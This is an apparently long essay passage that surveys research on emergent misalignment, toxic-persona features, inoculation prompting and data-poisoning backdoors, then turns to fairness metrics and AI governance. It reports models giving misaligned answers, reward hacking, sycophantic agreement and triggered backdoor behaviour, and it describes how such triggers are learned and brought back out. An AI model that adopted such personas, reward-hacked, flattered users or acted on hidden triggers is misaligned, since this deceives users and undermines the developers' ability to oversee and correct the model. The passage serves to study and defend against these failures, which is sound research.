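In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in four open models by training them on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on good advice in the same fields. An answer counted only if another model judged it both misaligned and reasonably coherent.

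In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the effect in GPT-4o after training it on bad advice about subjects from personal finance to science. One version, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect was about as large in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it does not come only from undoing that training.

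Even harmless training examples can cause some broad misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports this in GPT-4.1 after training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### The same code for a good reason

Betley and colleagues included two controls. In one, the assistant gave secure code, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. This model did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions either.

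The second control matters most for premise 4, because the model learned the same harmful skill. Tan and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without the legitimate reason. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference came from what the code implied about the assistant, since someone who supplies flawed code on request isn't necessarily malicious.

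Suppose a model initially gives a probability of 99% to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. Without being asked, the malicious character puts a flaw in 50% of its code and the helpful one in 5%. Each training example with an unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, so after three such examples its probability is about 91%. But if the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%. Training does not literally calculate these odds, but it does favour network weights that make the examples easier to predict.

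Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control in *Conditional misalignment*, then reworded the test questions to resemble the training examples by saying that the answers were for a class and for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%. With the same wording, GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The legitimate reason in the training examples therefore prevented most of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some remained and appeared when the questions gave the same reason.

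### A character the model already knew

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, each with its own direction. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and then proceeded in three steps:

1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after training on bad examples, using 44 test prompts.
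2. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each.
3. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, and looked up the texts that activated them.

The most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

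Wang and colleagues propose that training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining, because such a character makes bad advice more likely. The character also has other habits, which then appear in unrelated conversations.

Experiments with reinforcement learning support this. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, which contains much less information than a written example. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers still made it broadly misaligned, which suggests that the training drew on something the model already had. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

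Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors is about directions for character traits, like the ones used for steering in earlier sections. Vetter and colleagues cite it among several studies in which the directions linked to emergent misalignment were similar across different kinds of training data.

In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, steering a model could cause more misalignment than training it on bad examples. Amplifying a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, one associated with attempts to make an assistant "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. Amplifying randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment. However, only about a fifth of the features the researchers had flagged as suspicious could cause it, and in two of the four models, subtracting the strongest features did not reliably suppress it.

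### Reading about villains and answering as one

If these characters come from pretraining, one might expect more text about villains to bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic or moralising opinion writing. They then trained three of the models on such pages in two forms:

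- **Human-written text**, lightly cleaned up and paired with a question that it might answer.
- **Synthetic answers**, which GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same pages as inspiration.

Training on the human-written text produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and 32% of the answers in that case were incoherent. Training on the synthetic answers produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with only 5% incoherent. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate was 10.4% with these synthetic answers and 4.0% with synthetic answers based on randomly chosen pages. The villainous content therefore made a difference, but only in a form that taught the assistant how to answer.

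This supports premise 4, since it suggests that a model can be trained on text about villains without starting to behave like them. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples attach an existing character to the assistant's role. But the human-written pages may have failed simply because they were poor answers to questions. The models had also finished pretraining, so the experiment does not show what the same pages would do during pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that text about misbehaving AIs at that stage can make a model choose misbehaviour more often.

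### Detecting a character and playing it

The toxic-persona feature also detects misalignment well. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined from the aligned ones. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

A bank can keep race out of its lending model, but a language model uses the same feature to recognise a toxic character and to play it. This creates a dilemma for the argument from awareness. A developer who removes the feature might lose a way to recognise toxic characters and the model's own drift towards one, but keeping it leaves in place a character that the assistant can adopt after a few thousand bad examples.

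The dilemma is less severe than it sounds. GPT-4o already contained the feature before the extra training, yet gave no misaligned answers then in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. The steering experiments added the feature's direction at every word, which is very different from recognising a villain in a user's story. They instead challenge a stronger version of premise 4, in which representing a harmful character also does not make it easier to *train* a model to act like one.

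Nobody has tested that version directly. To do so, researchers would have to remove text about villains from the pretraining data and then check whether the model still became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code. Vetter and colleagues say such pretraining experiments were beyond their computing budget.

A developer may also be able to suppress the conduct without altering the model's representation of the villain. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that become less active in misaligned models, and reactivating some of them realigned the models. Vetter and colleagues found the same in Meta's Llama 3.1, where strengthening a feature linked to the model's role as an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. As with the hiring firm's constraint, the model keeps the knowledge, and a separate control governs how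 it is used.

### Naming the trait during training

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses what a model has learned about bad behaviour. During training, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes that training will tie the trait to the instruction instead of changing the model's default character.

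Tan and colleagues first tried this with harmless traits. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters.

| Instruction during training | Trait wanted afterwards | Answers with only that trait |
|---|---|---|
| Always respond in Spanish | Capital letters | 75% |
| Always write in capitals | Spanish | 96% |

These figures come from a test prompt that included a request for concise answers. Without that request, the first figure fell to 35%, so the method separated the traits less reliably than the table suggests.

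To test this on emergent misalignment, the researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, unpopular tastes and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. In terms of the two invented characters, the instruction already explains the flawed code, so the code is no longer evidence that the assistant is malicious by default. Tan and colleagues think the legitimate reason in Betley and colleagues' control worked the same way.

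In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating at coding tasks, flattering agreement with users, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. An instruction tended to work better if it brought out more of the bad behaviour before training, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow the instructions, so the researchers could not use this rule to choose an instruction.

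Wording can matter a great deal. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" prevented flattery much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Tan and colleagues similarly found that calling the assistant "malicious" worked much better than calling it "evil".

Inoculation also seems to depend on prior knowledge. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German, then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice". The instruction kept German from spreading to another character, Bob, who was supposed to speak Spanish. When they skipped the first step, the instruction did not work. By analogy, an instruction that mentions malice probably could not inoculate a model that has no concept of it. This supports the argument from awareness more directly than most results on toxic language, because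 the knowledge helps keep a bad trait from spreading.

### When the trait comes back

The weakness of inoculation is that the model can still show the trait. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in their inoculated models, although the models had learned to do the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated models by telling them to be "maximally truth-seeking", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model.

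The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time in the format used for those answers. They then trained ten inoculated models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time without this instruction. When it was present, the rate was nearly 100%. In many cases, models claimed to be Hitler even when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

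Training a model on answers it wrote itself reduced the problem. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the inoculation instruction led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Similar but harmless instructions no longer triggered any misalignment in the model trained on its own answers.

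Other remedies leave similar gaps. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on only about 120 examples of secure code, and it became aligned again on the standard questions. But Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, such a model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to format them like code. Mixing good and bad examples in training hid more misalignment. A GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation looked almost perfectly aligned, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the code format.

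### A quarantine learned in advance

Inoculation depends on what a model already associates with an instruction, so developers could try to teach the model a suitable association first. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They invented a token for a "quarantine" context and wrote documents about AIs that behave badly for research purposes in that context and normally everywhere else. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then trained it to give risky advice while telling it that it was in quarantine.

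The table shows how often the models were misaligned when the special token was absent. The comparison model received the same instructions during training but not the documents.

| Model and test instruction | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, ordinary instruction | 49% | 41% |
| Midtrained model, ordinary instruction | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
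| Midtrained model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained model, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved both risky advice and broader misalignment, while harmless habits such as answering in German still carried over. But a related word in the instruction undid much or all of the benefit, even though the special token was missing. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better than the documents at preventing risky advice and about as good at preventing broader misalignment.

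More documents did not always help. In a separate series of runs, broader misalignment was 19% with 300 million tokens and 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with enough examples, the bad behaviour becomes more memorable than the condition attached to it. The method also worked inconsistently in a smaller model from the same family.

Documents in which the quarantine context made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment, though by less, so some of the benefit did not come from understanding bad behaviour. Any strong association with a separate context may help to confine a trait to that context.

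### How clean examples can strengthen a hidden trait

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that good examples can help a model learn a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Developers might expect good examples to dilute bad ones instead.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, with an inoculation instruction that asked for it. When tested with that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, not much above the untrained model's 4.3%. When the researchers replaced 80% of the training examples with honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. It stayed at 4.5% when the model was tested without the inoculation instruction, so a standard test would have missed the change.

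A simpler experiment shows why. A model that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Training another copy of the same model on these lists did not make it speak German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael, although no list contained a German word.

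In the first case, every list comes with both the number task and the name, so the model cannot tell which one German goes with. The ordinary lists have the task without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here L is the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of "poisoned" examples, which carry the trait, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean examples. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

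The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example used the same kind of reasoning when it compared drivers of different races to separate the effect of race from that of aggression. The separation removed an unfairness in that case, but here it creates a hidden fault. Advocates of awareness want a model to distinguish harmful conduct clearly from ordinary conduct, but the model can also learn from clear contrasts exactly when to misbehave.

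The experiments used small models and artificial data, and the effect depended on close contrasts. When the clean examples were maths problems, 6.0% of answers were misaligned, a rate no higher than with reward hacking alone. A developer who uses inoculation still has a reason to test the model with the original instruction and to check how the training examples affect it in combination.

### Villains who only shout

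Aligned models can also fail in the opposite way, by playing harmful characters badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to continue scenes from fiction as one of 800 characters, divided equally into four moral levels. Other models deducted points for each line they found out of character, and longer dialogue earned a small bonus.

| Character | Average score |
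|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so the difficulty starts well before characters are outright evil. In one scene, a cunning queen was meant to charm her way into a rival's tower, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and threats of violence. A model that treated a historian's subjects this way would make every persecutor sound like a raging bigot and fail to represent people like the loan officer who wrote a polite memo.

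Yi and colleagues think that safety training conflicts with traits such as deceit and manipulation, and they also conclude that the failure points to a limited understanding of human psychology. The scores don't strongly support either explanation. Villains described as loyal lost more points on average (3.74) than those described as manipulative (3.39) or cruel (3.33), which is odd if safety training is the main obstacle. Another possible explanation is that complicated villains are harder to write.

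If aligned models don't understand subtle villains, premise 2 of the argument from awareness suggests that they will also miss subtle manipulation by real people. If they are only reluctant to write such characters, they might still recognise the manipulation. Yi and colleagues did not test whether the models recognise manipulation or compare them with their base versions, but other researchers could do both.

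| Test | Missing understanding predicts | Reluctance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more convincing of two villain scenes | The model often chooses the cruder one | The model chooses the subtler one |
| Give the base and aligned versions the same opening | Both write a crude villain | The base version writes a subtler one |
| Train briefly on a few well-written villains | Little improvement on new villains | Quick improvement on new villains |

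Safety training could also have damaged the understanding itself. In that case the base model would do better at both writing and recognising villains, so researchers would need to run the first test on both versions.

Some evidence hints at reluctance. The models that scored the scenes flagged the queen's rage as unsuited to a manipulative character, so at least some language models can detect the problem, although this does not show that Claude Opus 4.1 could. Emergent misalignment also shows how quickly training can bring out a harmful character in an aligned model. But amplifying the toxic persona made GPT-4o sound comically evil, the same crudeness that Yi and colleagues criticise. Removing a model's reluctance may therefore not be enough to produce a convincing villain.

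## Who sets the standard of correction and who may use the knowledge

Even if a model understood subtle villains and never acted like one, someone would still have to decide which outlooks it should correct for. Fairness researchers face a similar problem, because a lender cannot correct a model until someone has defined fair treatment. In their 2011 paper, Dwork and colleagues base that definition on the measure of how similar two people are that their Lipschitz condition uses. They assumed that this measure would be public and open to continual revision, and that typically a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Where nobody knows who is truly similar, they would accept the best approximation that society can agree on.

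Assigning a distance to every pair of loan applicants is impractical. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, propose having a panel of experts judge a small random sample of pairs. The experts may consider facts that the model never receives, such as race. This method needs fewer judgements but gives a weaker guarantee, that similar groups of people will be treated similarly on average if a fairly simple rule can pick out those groups. The experts still have to decide what makes two people similar. Kim and colleagues warn that credit scores, an obvious basis for comparing borrowers, may themselves reflect past discrimination.

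### Two fair rules that conflict

Comparing groups instead of pairs also requires a disputed choice. Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend. Of 100 defendants in each group, 50 in group A and 20 in group B would reoffend. The table shows how the tool treats group A and two ways it could treat group B. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B, first way | Group B, second way |
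|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

With the first way, a flag means an 80% chance of reoffending in both groups, but people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. The second way makes the error rates equal, but a flag means only a 50% chance of reoffending in group B. A judge who detains everyone flagged would detain many more people from B unnecessarily.

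Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with one equation:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here *p* is a group's base rate, the share of its members who would reoffend, and *v* is the share of flagged people who would reoffend. The two error rates are *f*, the share flagged among people who would not reoffend, and *m*, the share missed among people who would. For group A, f = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If *v* is the same in both groups but *p* differs, then *f* or *m* must also differ unless every flag is correct.

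In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. A score can be calibrated within each group and also balance its errors between them only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so a court could not avoid the conflict by abandoning the tool.

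The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no tool whose labels meant the same chance of reoffending for both races could have had equal error rates. Biased arrest records may have distorted these reoffending rates.

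The better rule depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look. It favours equal rates of false alarms for detention, because each one locks up somebody who would not have offended, and calibration for a medical score that a doctor compares with a single cutoff. These suggestions are sensible, but they rest on moral judgements about which mistakes are worst.

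Adding more criteria does not remove the need to choose. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ in any way, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail another. Their definition counts every difference between the groups as potential unfairness, including harmless ones, so failing a test does not necessarily mean the model does harm. They also show that a model can be approximately fair without losing all predictive power, although the loss grows as the groups' base rates diverge.

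The standard of correction is therefore disputed in fairness too, which supports the comparison with moral perspectives. But ProPublica and Northpointe could agree on how many defendants of each race had been arrested again, and each could state its standard of fairness as an equation. People who disagree about a moral outlook often cannot agree on what would count as a mistake.

### Standards that developers write

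For language models, the closest thing to Dwork and colleagues' public measure is the document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes it as a living document and lists changes made on August 18, including clearer guidance on how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises.

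Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new one focuses on helpfulness but also sets hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack.

These documents are public and open to revision, as Dwork and colleagues wanted, but the developer both writes the standard and builds the model that has to meet it. Dwork and colleagues distrusted the "vendor", the company that wants to classify people, and would have left classification to a separate party that holds the data. A developer can borrow principles from the United Nations, but it also chooses which ones and how to apply them.

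A written principle also leaves many cases open. Developers often settle these through the example answers and ratings they use in post-training, so the people or models that supply them set part of the standard. These labellers play a role like that of Kim and colleagues' expert panel, and they can disagree just as much. For instance, the student annotators who wanted to keep the sentence about asylum disagreed with three harm-detection models.

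### A view that people once condemned

If a US developer had built a language model in 1955 and hired members of the public as labellers, they would probably have marked a defence of marriage between Black and white people as a harmful moral perspective. Many states still banned such marriages, and most white Americans disapproved of them. Today most Americans would say that the labellers' view was harmful.

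A developer who filtered the training data by the 1955 standard would have removed essays defending interracial marriage, and the model would have learned about the defenders mainly from their opponents. A developer who chose awareness would have kept the essays and used post-training to stop the model from endorsing them. When public opinion changed, this second model would already have learned the defenders' reasons, and the developer would only have had to change how the model used them. On this argument, awareness is safer because people can reconsider a wrongly condemned view only if a person or a model still represents it.

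The argument is weaker than it seems. The essays would still have been in libraries, so the first developer could have trained a new model on them. Public opinion changed because people married, went to court and argued. A model could have contributed only by presenting the defenders' case well to someone who asked, which a model that recognised the case but suppressed it would not have done.

Awareness could even have made the labellers' error more harmful. A word filter would have missed a novel about a happily married interracial couple, but a model with a clear concept of the condemned view could have recognised the novel's message and steered readers away from it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, weak steering removed a much larger share of the toxicity from the model trained on 4chan than from the one trained on clean data. If better recognition had a similar effect on a wrongly condemned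 view, the aware model would have suppressed much more of what it should have kept.

If a developer wrongly condemns a view, the harm depends on what the developer corrects. If post-training limits only the model's own conduct and recommendations, the model can still explain the view on request, and readers can judge the explanation for themselves. If post-training suppresses the view wherever the model recognises it, awareness makes the bad standard more harmful. Advocates of awareness therefore have good reason to correct the model's conduct instead of its discussion of ideas.

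### A view that only some societies condemn

The 1955 case is easy to judge in hindsight. It is much harder to know what to do about the view that a doctor may help a dying patient end her life. The Netherlands and Canada allow this under certain conditions, while many other countries treat it as a serious crime. The definition of a harmful moral perspective does not help, because people disagree about whether this conduct is seriously harmful.

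A lender that wrongly thinks group B is risky can lend to more people in that group and see whether they repay. No comparable experiment can settle whether it is wrong for a doctor to help a patient die. Researchers can find out how many patients felt pressured or how many families approved, but people can accept those figures and still disagree.

One response is to use different standards in different places. Dwork and colleagues briefly raise a similar idea for online services, where users might choose from a menu of measures that protect different attributes. They leave open whether it makes sense to apply different measures to different people. For assisted dying, a model could describe the law where the user lives, give the main arguments on each side and let the user decide.

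However, local standards cannot settle every case. Some countries punish people for leaving their religion. A model that followed majority opinion there might treat a woman's reasons for leaving as a harmful perspective, and might even classify her private messages as dangerous. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a standard that overrides local opinion, such as a list of human rights, which some governments and believers will reject.

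One advantage of awareness here is that a model that represents both sides can show the user that people disagree and explain why, whereas a model trained on text filtered by one country's labellers may produce only that country's answer.

### When moral judgements affect other judgements

A mistaken moral standard could do more damage if it also changed a model's answers to questions that are not about morality. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral goodness with good grammar or a high price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication. They made four versions of each sentence with different numbers of grammatical errors, and another four that mentioned objects at different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch.

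People judged morality and grammar separately, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two ratings. The models' moral ratings agreed closely with people's, but their other ratings often depended on morality too. When rating grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

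The table shows how strongly some of the models' ratings correlated with people's moral ratings and with the logarithm of the objects' actual prices.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

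The two closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged grammar almost independently of morality, but morality still influenced their price ratings somewhat. Part of this influence may come from the task. The models had to rate the economic value of a sentence that described both a deed and an object, so they may sometimes have rated the deed, although Cho and colleagues tried several wordings.

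The researchers also reversed the activations of three open models along the direction linked to morality. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so moral information had been interfering with the price ratings. But it lowered the model's agreement with people's moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. Cho and colleagues do not recommend suppressing morality as a remedy, since it could make models less aligned in other ways.

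The study provides little evidence about whether models can handle disputed moral views, because almost everyone agrees about donating kidneys and selling fake medicine. But it suggests how a wrong standard could become harder to correct. If the 1955 model's moral verdict had influenced its other ratings, the model might also have rated the essays on interracial marriage as badly written, giving readers an apparently neutral reason to ignore them. Nobody has tested whether this happens with disputed views, or whether the effect extends to judgements of an argument's quality.

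### Who may hold data about race

Developers also have to decide who can use what a model has learned about harmful outlooks. Lenders and employers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because the data used to detect discrimination can also help someone discriminate. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) compares how three US industries handled this problem under the law at the time.

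Only mortgage lenders had to record applicants' race, and the Federal Reserve twice considered letting other lenders collect it. In 2003 it decided against this, partly because it thought collecting the data would lead to discrimination. Supporters of the change replied that data collection had not led to discrimination in mortgage lending.

Private employers with at least 100 employees had to report the race and sex of their workforce. Employers could use applicants' data to evaluate their hiring and improve their procedures, but not to choose whom to hire. Health insurers and hospitals collected data on race largely by choice, to find and reduce disparities. Experts advised those that had to estimate a patient's race to keep the estimate out of the patient's medical record and use it only in group statistics.

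Keeping no data also caused problems. In 2013, regulators found that Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers on car loans. Nobody had a record of who these borrowers were, so the CFPB estimated their race from surnames and addresses. As a result, some white borrowers received compensation cheques. But Bogen and colleagues caution that their examples do not prove that collecting data on race reduces discrimination.

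One proposal is for a trusted third party to hold the data on race and give a company only the results of an audit. This would separate the data from the company's decisions more strictly than most firms do, since the people who make the decisions would never have access to anyone's race.

### The European rule on correcting bias

The EU has chosen to let companies hold sensitive data themselves under strict conditions. Its AI Act originally allowed providers of "high-risk" AI systems to process data such as ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, replaced this provision with a new Article 4a. It extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that provide or use other AI systems and models. The processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and the organisation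 must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect people's privacy.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
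6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

A bank could therefore let a small audit team see applicants' ethnicity while keeping it from the loan officers and the lending model. But the fourth condition appears to rule out sending the data to an independent auditor, which makes Bogen and colleagues' third-party arrangement difficult. The article also states that the extended permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

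Two EU data protection bodies asked in January that the processing of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity requirement, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. The EU widened the lawful use of such data for correcting bias in the same year that US regulators gave lenders fewer ways to use race for that purpose.

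### Separating what a model knows from what users can get

An auditor can publish a bank's approval rates for each group without disclosing any applicant's race. Similarly, a separate detection model can warn a moderator that a conversation looks like grooming without showing anyone how to write the next message.

This does not work for explanation, where the useful result and the sensitive information are the same text. A good answer to the historian has to include the persecutors' reasons, and no summary statistic can replace them. A recruiter for an extremist group could use the same answer to persuade new members.

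Developers could instead control who is allowed to ask. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, that approved cybersecurity defenders may use for explicitly authorised work. A similar scheme for harmful outlooks might admit historians and content moderators. But a novelist, a teacher or someone who has just left an extremist group has nothing like the permission a security firm can show when a client has authorised it to test a network. Refusing them would also be a serious loss, because learning how cruelty can seem justified is part of an ordinary education.

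Restricting general explanations would probably do little good, since a recruiter can already find racist arguments in books and online. A model helps him more when it tailors an argument to one lonely teenager and answers each of the teenager's doubts. Restricting personalised persuasion therefore makes more sense than restricting the subject, although a determined recruiter could still adapt a general explanation himself.

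Access controls also don't change how the model itself behaves, because its knowledge of a harmful outlook stays in the network that makes its decisions, whoever is logged in. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues trained a model to recognise harmful text without learning to write it. This partly separates the two abilities within a single network, but somewhat weakens the model's ability to explain. If the developer releases the weights, users can train the model further and may undo the separation.

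A developer also cannot easily follow the EU's rule on deletion. A bank can erase its records of applicants' ethnicity once it has corrected the bias, but removing a perspective from a trained model is much harder, and the model may still need that perspective to recognise new euphemisms.

Independent testing carries over from fairness more easily. Dwork and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use a similarity measure to certify a classifier even if the measure depends on data the classifier never receives. Similarly, an outside body could write its own standard for a language model and keep its test cases secret from the developer. It could check whether the model explains the loan officer's reasoning to a historian and whether the model ever applies that reasoning to a borrower. The developer would still control what the model knows, but would no longer be the only judge of how the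 model uses that knowledge.
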